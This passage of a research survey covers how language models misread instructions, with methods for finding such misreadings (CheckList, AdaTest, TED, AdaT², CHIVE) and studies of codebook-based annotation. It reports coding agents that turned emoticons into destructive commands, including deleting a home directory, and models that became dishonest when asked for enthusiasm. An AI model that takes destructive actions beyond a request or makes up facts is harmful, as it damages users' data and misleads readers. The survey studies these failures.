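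The models were two versions of GPT-3, the untuned davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. When the demonstrations fit both a sentiment rule and a topic rule, text-davinci-002 followed sentiment 92.4% of the time and davinci 56.1%. Si and colleagues then tried to move the models to the other rule. They added an instruction that described it, used label words that suggested it, replaced half the demonstrations with ones that fit only that rule, or added a line of explanation to each demonstration. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment, in percent.

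| Intended rule | No help | Instruction | Label words | Clearer demonstrations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: film or restaurant | 92.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 26.4 |
| Length of the review | 98.6 | 81.1 | 27.7 | 76.1 | 42.6 |
| Words in capitals | 98.4 | 61.7 | 87.2 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| Final punctuation mark | 99.1 | 85.4 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 50.5 |

A short instruction almost completely reversed the preference for sentiment over topic. For punctuation, even an explicit instruction to answer "1" for an exclamation mark and "0" for a full stop had little effect.

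The drop from 99.1% to 50.5% with explanations doesn't show that the model began to use punctuation, because a model that guessed or gave every text the same label would also score 50%. Only a figure well below 50% would show that it had adopted the intended rule. The model may also have failed on punctuation because it was bad at checking the last character of a text, rather than because it misread the instruction.

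Another of their experiments does rule out a lack of skill. It used yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the instruction told text-davinci-002 to label each question by its verb, "1" for "is" or "was" and "0" for "do", "does" or "did". In 83.5% of cases, the label instead matched the answer to the question, slightly more often than with no instruction (79.7%). When the researchers dropped the instruction and used the label words "be" and "do" after the cue "Question word?", 99.9% of the labels matched the verb, so the model could do the task even though a plain description had failed to get it to. The untuned davinci behaved similarly with film and restaurant reviews. Instructing it to sort them by source raised its use of sentiment from 56.1% to 77.6%, while suitable label words cut it to 1.0%.

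These results are only indirect evidence about zero-shot instructions. Without an added instruction, the demonstrations fit both rules, so following sentiment was a preference rather than a mistake. The models are also long out of date, since Si and colleagues ran them in January 2023.

Later studies have used ambiguous demonstrations on newer models for other purposes. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, mixed ambiguous examples with a single decisive one. Turning "aa" into "aaaa", for example, could mean adding two letters or doubling them, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two. They mostly trained their models on these tasks first and excluded wrong answers, because they were testing whether common interpretability methods could find the decisive example. *Out of Support, Not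 Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous demonstrations with ones that pinned down a single rule, on two Qwen models. Accuracy was consistently higher with the second kind, and the gap generally grew as the researchers added more demonstrations. So the evidence in the demonstrations affected these newer models' accuracy, but an accuracy score doesn't identify the rule they used when that evidence was ambiguous.

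### People have default readings too

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested people and models on similar puzzles. A sentence such as "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. Two labelled examples fitted a rule about either the animal or the location, but the two rules gave different labels for a third sentence. The instruction either named the category to look for or replaced it with "[category withheld]".

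When the instruction named the category, people scored 100% on five of the six tasks. The largest models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close, while the other models, including untuned ones about the size of GPT-3, did relatively poorly. When the instruction withheld the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as they should have.

The one exception was the task of spotting a negation such as "was not", on which people scored 100% even when nobody had told them what to look for. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that negation stands out to people in a way that it doesn't to models. The figure comes from very few people, because each participant saw only one prompt and at most 51 people, across all six tasks, got the instruction with the category withheld. Still, it is a good reason to try the original prompt on people before concluding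 that a model misread it. People also guess the task when a prompt doesn't state it, and their guess may differ from both what the researcher meant and what the model did.

In a more practical example, Tamkin and colleagues showed text-davinci-002 two commands for creating online storage, both for users with Japanese names and both choosing a data centre in Japan. When the next user had another kind of name, the model sometimes picked a different data centre, and it did so far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Testing the prompt only with Japanese names would not have revealed this. Adding an example with the same kind of name as the new user's nearly eliminated the problem.

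Asking the model which task it has adopted can't replace testing it with disagreement items. After 20 examples, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did well on the tasks but struggled to name the category in most of them. A model's stated certainty may be more useful when an instruction is incomplete. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), three models and a group of people followed building instructions, some of which left out details. The models were more than 95% accurate with complete instructions, and both models and people gave lower certainty ratings when details were missing.

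### Emoticons read as code

The rival reading can also come from another language. Someone who asks a coding assistant to "delete the directory ~" may intend the tilde as a friendly flourish, but in a Unix shell `~` means the user's home directory. *False Friends in the Shell* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) describes an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini that responded to such a request with a command to delete the whole home directory.

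To measure how common this is, one study started with about 62,000 emoticons from online forums and kept the 20,522 that share symbols with Bash, Python, SQL or JavaScript. Two experts reviewed 1,000 of these and accepted them all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote short coding conversations for 21 kinds of task. Each conversation ended in a request with a gap for an emoticon and came with the correct response. GPT-5.1 checked whether the conversations made sense and the responses were right, and 263 of the 315 templates passed. Filling the gaps with different emoticons produced 3,757 cases.

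Jiang and colleagues ran every case five times on six models from 2025. A program checked whether the replies contained valid code and whether the code matched the correct response exactly. If valid code didn't match, Gemini 3 Flash judged whether it did the same thing as the correct response. They compared the automatic labels with human ones on 100 cases and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

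The average confusion rate was 38.6%, ranging from 34.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 43.8% for GLM-4.6. More than 90% of the confused replies were valid code that would run without warning. Gemini 3 Flash rated about half of these as going beyond what the user wanted, for example by deleting extra files. Only 0.4% of replies included a request for clarification, most of them from Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some individual cases are clear misreadings. One user told GLM-4.6 that a file called draft_notes.txt was no longer needed and asked it to delete the file, ending the request with the emoticon `!(^^)!`. The model deleted the file and then tried to delete something called `!(^^)!`, which the request doesn't call for on any reading as ordinary English.

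The overall rate is less clear, because it counts every reply that differed from the correct response, whether or not the emoticon caused the mistake. Jiang and colleagues had told Claude to leave details, such as the name of the object to delete, out of the final request so that a symbol could plausibly fill the space. Some of these requests may have been hard to follow even without an emoticon. The 38.6% is the share of answers that failed to match the intended reading, and the study doesn't report how many matched the rival one. A program could have estimated that number by checking whether pieces of the emoticon appeared in the code.

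On a subset of 210 cases, the researchers added a warning that the user often writes emoticons and that the model should not mistake them for code. The average confusion rate barely changed, going from 42.0% to 41.6%, with a decrease for four models and an increase for two. The researchers take this as a sign that the confusion lies deep in the models. The result would also make sense if many of the errors had nothing to do with emoticons, since the warning couldn't fix those.

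The same problem affects their finding that short conversations are riskier. Requests with no earlier conversation made up 43% to 49% of the confused cases, depending on the model. These figures appear to be shares of the errors, not error rates, so they also depend on how many cases of each kind the dataset contained.

Running the templates with the gap left empty would have given a baseline error rate. With five runs on each of the six models, this would have added only 7,890 replies to the 112,710 that the study collected.

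## Searching for misreadings that nobody has suspected

The test for one known rival reading requires two written rules, so a researcher who hasn't thought of the second rule can't use it. Suppose the congestion charge model takes "support" to mean complying with the charge by paying it. It labels "I pay it every morning like everyone else, and it should go" as support, and "Great scheme, I take the bus now so I never pay" as opposition. A researcher who suspected only that the model was judging tone would collect comments from angry supporters and cheerful opponents, and would mistake the errors about paying for noise.

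A search therefore has to find both wrong answers and a rule that explains them. The older methods depend on a person's imagination for both. The newer ones use language models for more of the work, which reduces the human effort but adds new ways to miss a misreading.

### Tests that people write

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed an idea from software engineering, where testers check a program one function at a time without looking at its code. Their method, CheckList, is a grid. Each row is a language ability, such as handling negation, names, changes over time, or who did what to whom. The columns are three types of test:

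- A *minimum functionality test* uses simple items with known answers. "I didn't love the food" should count as negative.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another.
- A *directional test* makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

The tester picks a cell of the grid, writes an example and turns it into a template, such as "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}". Word lists fill the gaps, and a language model can suggest more words. The tester then runs the model being tested on the resulting sentences and calculates its failure rate. Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled texts, because they only compare the model's answers before and after a change to the text.

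The method found failures that ordinary test scores had not revealed. A BERT model trained on film reviews was 91.5% accurate on review sentences containing a negation, but failed 84.8% of simple items like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Another test checked whether five sentiment models gave more weight to the author's opinion than to other people's, as in "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional." Each model failed between 30% and 68% of these items. None of these models was following an instruction, so they failed because they lacked a skill or had learned a shortcut, but a stance model could make the same mistake.

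Ribeiro and colleagues also had people try CheckList. The Microsoft team behind one of the commercial sentiment models spent about five hours with it, came up with roughly 30 tests, and found many bugs that its extensive testing had missed. In a separate study, 18 people had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. The table gives averages per person.

| | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
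|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Items per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of abilities. The templates multiplied the number of items but added less than one bug per person. With six people in each group, the difference between the last two columns could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found, although a new rater gave nearly identical totals.

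So people find more when they have a list of where to look, but the list doesn't help with what it leaves out. Someone working through CheckList's abilities would test the congestion charge prompt for typos, negation and names, and none of these rows covers paying. They could add a row for facts about the author that shouldn't affect the label, but would still have to think of paying as one of those facts.

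### Tests that a model proposes

NLP Summit's *Adaptive Testing of NLP models*, the announcement of a talk, calls human effort and creativity the biggest barriers to using CheckList. AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced, has a language model think up the tests. They used GPT-3. The loop works as follows:

1. The language model proposes tests for the model under examination.
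2. A person keeps the valid ones and organises them.
3. The person's feedback steers the next proposals, so that a failure from one round can suggest tests for the next.
4. Once there are enough bugs, the developers fix them, for instance by fine-tuning the model, and testing starts again.

Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* notes that the finished tests are in effect labelled data, so they can also be used to fix the bugs. In experiments on eight tasks, with both experts and non-experts, Ribeiro and Lundberg found that AdaTest made people five to ten times as effective at finding bugs as existing approaches did.

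To find an unsuspected misreading of "support" with CheckList, the researcher must imagine a post by someone who pays the charge but wants it gone. With AdaTest, the researcher only has to see such a post labelled "support" and recognise that the label is wrong. This is much easier, because the researcher knows what "support" was supposed to mean.

The proposing model still has to come up with the post, though, and one that also associates support with paying may never write a post that separates the two. Steering towards known failures has a drawback too, because it sends the search deeper into places where bugs have already appeared. AdaTest++, an extended version of the tool, gives the person more control over the direction. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes how its developers interviewed experts, turned their search strategies into reusable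 prompts, and watched industry practitioners use the tool while thinking aloud. Such sessions are better evidence of how people search than of how much more they find.

### Comparing the effects of phrases

Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) present TED ("thesaurus error detector") in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*. The method looks for phrases that change a model's output in ways people wouldn't expect, without starting from test items. It compares two thesauruses, one showing which phrases have similar effects on the model and the other showing which phrases people expect to have similar effects.

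To build the model's thesaurus, TED first has the model write something with the phrase in the prompt, for example "write an enthusiastic article about cats". It then returns to the plain prompt, "write an article about cats", and calculates which small change to the numbers representing that prompt would do most to make the enthusiastic article more likely:

$$e_{\text{op}}(w) = \nabla_{e(x_\emptyset)} \log p(o_w \mid x_\emptyset)$$

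Here $w$ is the phrase, $x_\emptyset$ is the plain prompt, $e(x_\emptyset)$ is the list of numbers that represents that prompt, and $o_w$ is the text the model wrote when the prompt included the phrase. The gradient, $\nabla$, is the direction in which the probability rises fastest. Jones and colleagues used only the numbers for the first token of the user's message, a choice they call arbitrary, and averaged the gradients over 100 prompts.

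Each phrase now has a direction, and TED compares two directions by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(w_1, w_2) = \frac{e_{\text{op}}(w_1) \cdot e_{\text{op}}(w_2)}{\lVert e_{\text{op}}(w_1)\rVert \, \lVert e_{\text{op}}(w_2)\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the same direction, and −1 means opposite directions. For Llama 3 8B, TED counted two phrases as similar at 0.98 or above and as dissimilar below −0.5. For Mistral 7B, the thresholds were 0.93 and −0.1. TED ignored pairs with values in between, which left 1,260 of 27,084 possible pairs.

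For the human thesaurus, three crowdworkers judged, for each remaining pair, whether making a text fit one phrase should be expected to make it fit the other too. A pair counted as expected or unexpected only if all three agreed. Jones and colleagues also built a cheaper version in which a language model predicted what people would say.

The two thesauruses can differ in two ways. In an *unexpected side effect*, two phrases affect the model similarly, although people expect their effects to differ. For example, a request for a "light-hearted" text may produce an insulting one. In an *inadequate update*, people expect two phrases to affect the model similarly, but their effects differ. For example, asking for a "thorough" text may fail to make it more detailed.

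A clash is only a prediction, so TED tests it. The model answers 100 prompts with and without the phrase, and GPT-4 judges which text fits the other phrase better. The success rate is the share of prompts on which the predicted change appears. As a baseline, Jones and colleagues chose pairs that clash with human expectations in the same way, but did so without consulting the model's thesaurus. The table gives average success rates in percent, using the human thesaurus. The model revised its own answers to ethical questions in the editing task and wrote articles, memos and similar pieces in the writing task.

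| Failure type | Model | Editing: baseline → TED | Writing: baseline → TED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected side effect | Mistral 7B | 44.0 → 71.0 | 36.6 → 66.5 |
| Unexpected side effect | Llama 3 8B | 43.2 → 85.6 | 48.1 → 79.7 |
| Inadequate update | Mistral 7B | 10.9 → 30.4 | 6.6 → 29.8 |
| Inadequate update | Llama 3 8B | 14.1 → 61.5 | 12.2 → 28.0 |

The baseline for side effects is high because the judge compares two texts, and one will often seem slightly more insulting by chance. Consistent side effects are more convincing. With Llama 3, 56.7% of TED's pairs reached a 90% success rate in each task, compared with 6.7% of baseline pairs in editing and 10% in writing.

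The figures for inadequate updates come from very small samples. TED normally tested 30 pairs per cell, but the margins of error reported for these figures imply about 11 pairs for Mistral and only two or three for Llama 3.

When Jones and colleagues asked Llama 3 for "enthusiastic" pieces, they were more "dishonest" than its plain ones 97% of the time. One enthusiastic article said the James Webb Space Telescope had found water vapour in the Martian atmosphere, possibly a sign of life. When Mistral edited its answers to be "witty", they became more "harassing" in 78% of cases and more "incendiary" in 97%. These are comparisons, so a text that is "more harassing" than a bland one may still be mild. For example, a playful article that Jones and colleagues list as more "unpleasant" tells wildlife photographers that animals don't need their "paparazzi vibes".

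GPT-4's judgments were reasonably close to people's. The annotators were unanimous on three quarters of the 200 examples checked, and GPT-4's judgments matched theirs on 97% of those.

None of this makes "dishonest" a plausible meaning of "enthusiastic", since nobody who asks for enthusiasm could plausibly be asking for lies. A human copywriter given the same request might exaggerate too. Jones and colleagues deliberately measure only whether the model does what people expect, not why. TED finds surprising effects of wording, some of which may be misreadings.

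### A thesaurus for labels

TED was built for phrases that shape a long text, but a stance label is a single word. To search for misreadings of "support", a researcher would have to compare questions instead of style words. The list might include "Does the author support the charge?", "Does the post sound positive?", "Does the author pay the charge?" and a few hundred others written by a language model. Jones and colleagues did not try this, so what follows is only a sketch.

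The gradients would no longer be necessary, because the answers themselves are easy to compare. For every question $q$ and post $x$, the researcher could record how strongly the model leans towards yes:

$$s_q(x) = \log p(\text{yes} \mid q, x) - \log p(\text{no} \mid q, x)$$

Two questions have similar effects on the model if their scores rise and fall together across many posts. Liu and Shi measured this correlation for stance and sentiment labels. A search would measure it for pairs of questions that nobody had thought to compare.

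The human side needs a larger change. The researcher needs people's answers to both questions on a sample of posts. Asking people whether the two questions mean the same isn't enough, because questions with different meanings can have correlated answers. For example, people who pay without complaint may well favour the charge more often than others. If the correlation between answers about support and answers about paying is 0.8 for the model and 0.3 for people, the pair deserves a closer look.

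A high correlation between the model's answers to two questions doesn't show which question it misread. It may have read "support" as paying, or read the question about paying as one about support. Posts for which people answer the two questions differently can show which, and they are also the disagreement items for a proper test.

### Rules taken from an agent's own replies

Customer service agents have to follow policies that outsiders often can't see. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) tests such agents by conversation alone, looking for *boundaries*, the points at which a policy requires the agent to start behaving differently. For example, an airline might require all flights in a reservation to have the same cabin class. The boundary then lies between a request to move both business-class flights to economy and a request to move only one.

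A language model first talks to the agent in 24 exploratory sessions. Another step extracts statements from the agent's replies, each describing a condition and the behaviour to expect under it, and a check removes statements that the replies don't support. A test generator then writes a plain test from a statement, or alters the test using one of 91 instructions, such as leaving out a required detail. A selection rule learns which instructions tend to produce usable tests. A judge model reads each finished conversation and marks it as pass, fail or inconclusive.

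The method produced 1,176 tests across four domains. A separate model with access to the policies judged 74.3% to 88.3% of the tests to be valid boundary tests, depending on the domain. When Lin and colleagues ran the valid tests on the original agents, 15 got a fail verdict, and a human expert confirmed a real fault in 12 of them. AgentEval, an earlier method, had 18 fail verdicts, and the expert confirmed 6. The expert was one of the researchers and knew which method had produced each test, so these counts could be somewhat biased.

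The method can catch an agent that applies a rule in one conversation and breaks it in another, but not one that misreads the rule every time. Its expected answers come from the agent's own replies, on the assumption that the agent usually follows its policy. If an agent always misread the cabin rule, it would explain its misreading to the customer, the extraction step would record that misreading as the rule, and the agent would pass the resulting test.

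Most of the tests also cover only one side of a boundary. In the airline domain, they covered 75 documented boundaries but both sides of only 13. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a one-sided test can't show whether the agent distinguishes the two sides. An agent that refuses every cabin change would pass the test with the single flight, just as a model that reports tone passes a test made up of agreement items.

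### Surprise at the input

A warning before the model answers would save running most of these tests. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, tried to predict errors from how surprising a model finds the text it has to read. The *surprisal* of a token $t_i$ is

$$\text{SPR}(t_i) = -\log_2 P(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

where $t_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. Mi and colleagues combined surprisal with three related measures, including how widely the model spread its guesses over possible next tokens. They computed these measures for whole sentences and for the phrase most likely to cause trouble, then trained small classifiers to predict which items a model would get wrong.

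They used five datasets of figurative language, in which a model had to decide, for instance, whether an idiom was meant literally. The table shows some of the F1 scores for detecting errors, in percent. The baseline uses only the probability of the model's most likely next token, averaged over the sentence.

| Model | Task | Baseline | Whole sentence | With the marked phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
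| Llama 3.1 8B | idioms (DICE) | 0.0 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | metaphors (TroFi) | 0.0 | 20.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | idioms (DICE) | 0.0 | 5.7 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | idioms (DICE) | 85.0 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | metonymy (ConMeC) | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.8 |

The high scores for the smallest model are less impressive than they look. If a model gets a share $p$ of the items wrong, a classifier that flags every item has an F1 of

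$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

When 98% of the items are wrong, flagging every item gives an F1 of 99%. The near-identical scores in the last row suggest that the classifiers were flagging almost everything. For the larger models, the features clearly add something to the baseline, which never flagged an error correctly. But flagging every item would also give an F1 of 42.1% if the model got about 27% of them wrong, so these warnings may not save much work.

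Surprise also may not reveal a misread instruction. An idiom used literally is odd text, but "I pay it every morning like everyone else, and it should go" is ordinary. Every word of it could be predictable to a model that still labels the author a supporter. The classifier would have to be trained on errors that someone had already labelled, and even a correct warning wouldn't show which task the model had performed.

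### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduces CHIVE, a pipeline that automates finding the cause of a strange answer. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigating model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags an unexpected behaviour. It then proposes causes and tests them in 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. An independent judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation. Each investigation costs about one to two dollars.

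In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script with this function:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

The function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11 when called with 10 and 2. Gemma incorrectly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered it, but `multiplier` and `offset` did not. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names usually mean instead of what the code does.

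Another case is closer to a misread request. A model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted" instead. The model seems to have taken a figure of speech as a description of addiction.

Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits and don't treat the written explanations as established, because many are probably partly wrong or leave out other causes. In their evaluation data, an edit counts as changing a behaviour if it moves the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moves the rate by at most 15. They also filter out edits that change several things at once and behaviours that shift for no apparent reason, such as a character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after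 a small rewording.

They also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity could help another model predict the effect of editing a prompt. With each tool, that model did no better than when it read the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. The tools were therefore no substitute for editing the prompt and running the model again.

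CHIVE can only investigate outputs that the investigating model identifies as odd. A wrong range for a function is easy to notice, but the label "oppose" below an angry post looks normal, particularly to an investigator that also reads "support" as sentiment. Giving the investigator the researcher's written rule for stance would help, since it could then compare each label with the rule.

### What each method needs and what it misses

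| Method | What it needs | What it misses | How it removes false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList | a person to write tests; the model's answers | readings that the person doesn't think of | the person reviews the failures |
| AdaTest | a person to check tests; a model to propose them | readings that no proposed test separates | the person discards invalid tests |
| TED | people to compare phrases; gradients from inside the model | phrases that are not on the list | new outputs with and without the phrase |
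| AdaT² | conversations with the agent; several helper models | misreadings that the agent applies consistently | a check of statements against replies; expert review in the evaluation |
| Surprisal | labelled errors; probabilities for the input tokens | errors on ordinary-looking text | only the classifier's threshold |
| CHIVE | many responses per prompt; a capable investigating model | errors that look normal to the investigator | repeated runs of edited prompts; a judge model; filters |

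A researcher with a labelling prompt and no access to the model's internals could combine several of these methods. A language model could propose posts, as in AdaTest, and the researcher could identify the ones that were labelled wrongly. An investigating model could then suggest what those posts have in common and test the suggestion by editing them, as in CHIVE. This leaves a person to judge the labels, which is the step where knowing the intended reading matters most.

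### From a failure to a misreading

If a researcher tries enough rules on ten wrongly labeled posts, one will usually explain them all by luck. A rule chosen to fit those posts is therefore not yet evidence of a misreading.

Suppose an investigating model suggests 40 rules, and the researcher checks each on 20 posts with two possible labels. Suppose also that none of the rules has anything to do with the model's answers, so each matches any given answer half the time. The chance that a particular rule matches at least 15 of the 20 answers is about 2%. The chance that at least one of the 40 does so is

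$$1 - (1 - 0.0207)^{40} \approx 0.57$$

if the rules succeed or fail independently. The search would more often than not produce a respectable-looking misreading out of nothing. On 20 new posts, however, the winning rule would again have only a 2% chance of matching 15.

So the researcher should write the rule down, collect new posts for which the rule and the intended reading give different labels, and record the rule's label for each before running the model. For the rule about paying, half the posts would come from supporters who avoid the charge and half from opponents who pay it. The posts should also differ in wording from the ones that suggested the rule. If every opponent writes "I pay it every morning", the model may be reacting to that phrase rather than to the fact that the person pays.

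## What researchers observe when models annotate texts from a codebook

Suppose a political scientist wants to count protests in 10,000 news reports. Most people share a rough idea of what a protest is, but they may disagree about whether to count a lone hunger striker, a crowd that smashes shop windows or a rally in favour of the government. Social scientists settle such cases in a *codebook*, the written rules coders use to assign texts to categories. They call the loose everyday notion of a protest the *background concept* and the version in the codebook the *systematised concept*. When a researcher gives a model the codebook, the systematised concept is the intended reading of "protest", and the background concept is the most obvious alternative.

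Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared the definitions of four projects that collect data on political events:

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest participants | "a large number" | three | one (implied) | no minimum |
| Violence by protesters | counts | doesn't count | separate subclass | counts |
| Protest in favour of a policy | not mentioned | doesn't count | diplomatic cooperation | "rally" |
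| Online protest | probably doesn't count | doesn't count | not mentioned | counts |
| Labour strike | counts | doesn't count | separate subclass | not coded, for lack of resources |

The Crowd Counting Consortium counts a crowd that smashes windows as a protest, but ACLED does not. Neither classification is wrong, because the projects collect data for different purposes.

Human coders given only the word "protest" would soon ask whether strikes count. A language model will label 10,000 reports without asking, so the researcher may never notice that the definition is incomplete. The model has misread the task only when the codebook settles a case and the model labels it differently.

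### Three political science codebooks

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, looked for such cases using three codebooks and texts that people had already coded with them. BFRS sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. CCC, from the Crowd Counting Consortium, has eight categories for events in the United States. The Manifesto Project's codebook has 142 categories for sentences from party programmes. Halterman and Keith tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

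Halterman and Keith propose five stages for any project of this kind:

- **Stage 0:** write the codebook in a fixed format, with a label, a definition, clarifications, exclusions and examples for each category.
- **Stage 1:** run tests that need no hand-labelled texts.
- **Stage 2:** label a small set of texts by hand and score the model on them.
- **Stage 3:** find out why the model makes its errors.
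- **Stage 4:** if the score is too low, train the model on labelled examples.

Stages 1 and 3 include seven behavioural tests, in the spirit of CheckList:

| Test | What the researcher does | Labelled texts needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | checks that every reply is a label from the codebook | no |
| Definition recovery | pastes in a definition from the codebook and asks for its label | no |
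| Codebook examples | asks for the labels of the codebook's own examples | no |
| Order | reverses or shuffles the categories and compares the answers | no |
| Exclusion rule | adds an arbitrary exception to the codebook, a trigger word to the text, both or neither | yes |
| Generic labels | replaces the label words with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | yes |
| Swapped labels | gives each definition another category's label word | yes |

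On BFRS, three of the four models did well on the first three tests, which require little more than finding a passage in the prompt. All four were sensitive to the order of the categories. Halterman and Keith dropped the weakest model, OLMo-7B, and continued with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Both models did poorly on the exclusion rule. This test added an exception to the codebook, saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a remark in support of elephants to the text. The model should reject the category only when both are present, and it must answer correctly in all four conditions to pass. One condition is the original text with the original codebook, so a model that codes only about half of the texts correctly can't pass often. The poor result therefore partly reflects the models' low accuracy. Scores also fell with generic and swapped labels,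 so the models were relying partly on the label words.

Halterman and Keith found similar evidence when they removed parts of the BFRS codebook to see how much each contributed to Mistral's score. Mistral scored highest with the full codebook, but when the other parts of the entries were removed, it scored higher with the label alone than with the label and its definition.

They also read a sample of Mistral's answers. Mistral labelled a manifesto sentence calling for more education funding "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)", although the codebook explicitly excludes education from the welfare category. Many people would call education spending welfare, so the background concept seems to have overridden the codebook. In a cruder error, a report with the word "rally" in its opening sentence got the label RALLY, although it fitted the definition of a demonstration. In the manifesto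 sample, 45% of answers broke the rules about labels, for example by giving several at once or inventing one, so much of the low score on that codebook comes from format errors.

### What training on labelled examples changes

For stage 4, Halterman and Keith trained the models on prompts that contained the codebook, a text and the correct label. The table gives F1 in percent before and after this training, averaged over the labels with more weight for the common ones.

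| Codebook | Always giving the most common label | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFRS | 16 | 57 → 81 | 53 → 82 |
| CCC | 51 | 61 → 68 | 65 → 72 |
| Manifestos | 3 | 19 → not trained (out of memory) | 15 → 38 |

The format of the codebook also affects performance. With the original wording of the CCC codebook instead of the restructured one, Llama scored 48% before training, slightly worse than always giving the most common label.

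The large gains on BFRS don't show that the trained models follow the codebook better, because every training prompt for a dataset contained the same codebook, so a model could learn which texts get which label without using the definitions. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same three datasets in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the labelled texts, then gave them codebooks with every definition under the wrong label. Training raised the share of answers that matched the original labels by 5 to 29 percentage points in all six combinations of model and dataset. The share that matched the rearranged definitions rose reliably in only one combination, by 2 points, and fell for both models on CCC.

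This is harmless if a researcher only wants more labels like the existing ones. But a researcher who trains a model on old labels and then tightens the definition of "riot" may keep getting riots in the old sense. (Mishra and colleagues moved whole definitions between labels and did not test small revisions of this kind.)

Worked examples in the prompt raise the same doubt. When Mishra and colleagues added the 20 most similar labelled reports to each BFRS prompt, Mistral's score rose from 54.8% to 77.4%. A vote among the labels of those 20 reports, without a language model, achieved 93% of that gain.

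### More detail in the codebook

Small models may do badly with a codebook because its rules are hard to find or apply. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tests this with PLOVER, a scheme for coding what one political actor does to another. PLOVER's categories depend on details that a word's everyday meaning doesn't settle. If an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the code is THREATEN. If he carries it out, the code is PROTEST, and if he ends it after negotiations, the code is YIELD.

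He and colleagues had four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters code 1,033 examples with three levels of guidance. With only the names of the 15 categories, the models' average macro-F1 was 45.7%. Short definitions raised it to 57.4%, and adding examples and rules for easily confused categories raised it to 63.3%. When the researchers merged the categories into "cooperation" and "conflict", the full guidance made little difference (89.3% without, 91.4% with). The codebook helped most where the categories depart from common sense, which is good evidence that the models used it.

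The models did not use the codebook consistently. Reversing the order of the entries in the fullest codebook changed 21.2% of the answers on a subset of 312 examples, although the definitions stayed the same. Random sampling can't explain this, because the models always gave their most probable answer. Accuracy hardly changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%, so about as many answers became wrong as became right. Comparing only the accuracy scores would therefore not reveal the inconsistency.

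He and colleagues also renamed and swapped the labels, but they left some of the old names elsewhere in the prompt, so the low scores on those tests are hard to interpret. An older system, which used a decision tree and handwritten statements based on the codebook, scored 82.4% on the same benchmark, so faulty human labels can't account for most of the gap between the models' 63.3% and a perfect score.

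### Models that agree with people as often as people agree

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text is about taxes or contains negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts per study. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the texts. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled the same texts with the same codebooks, without conferring.

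Nakamura and colleagues did not treat anyone's labels as correct. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

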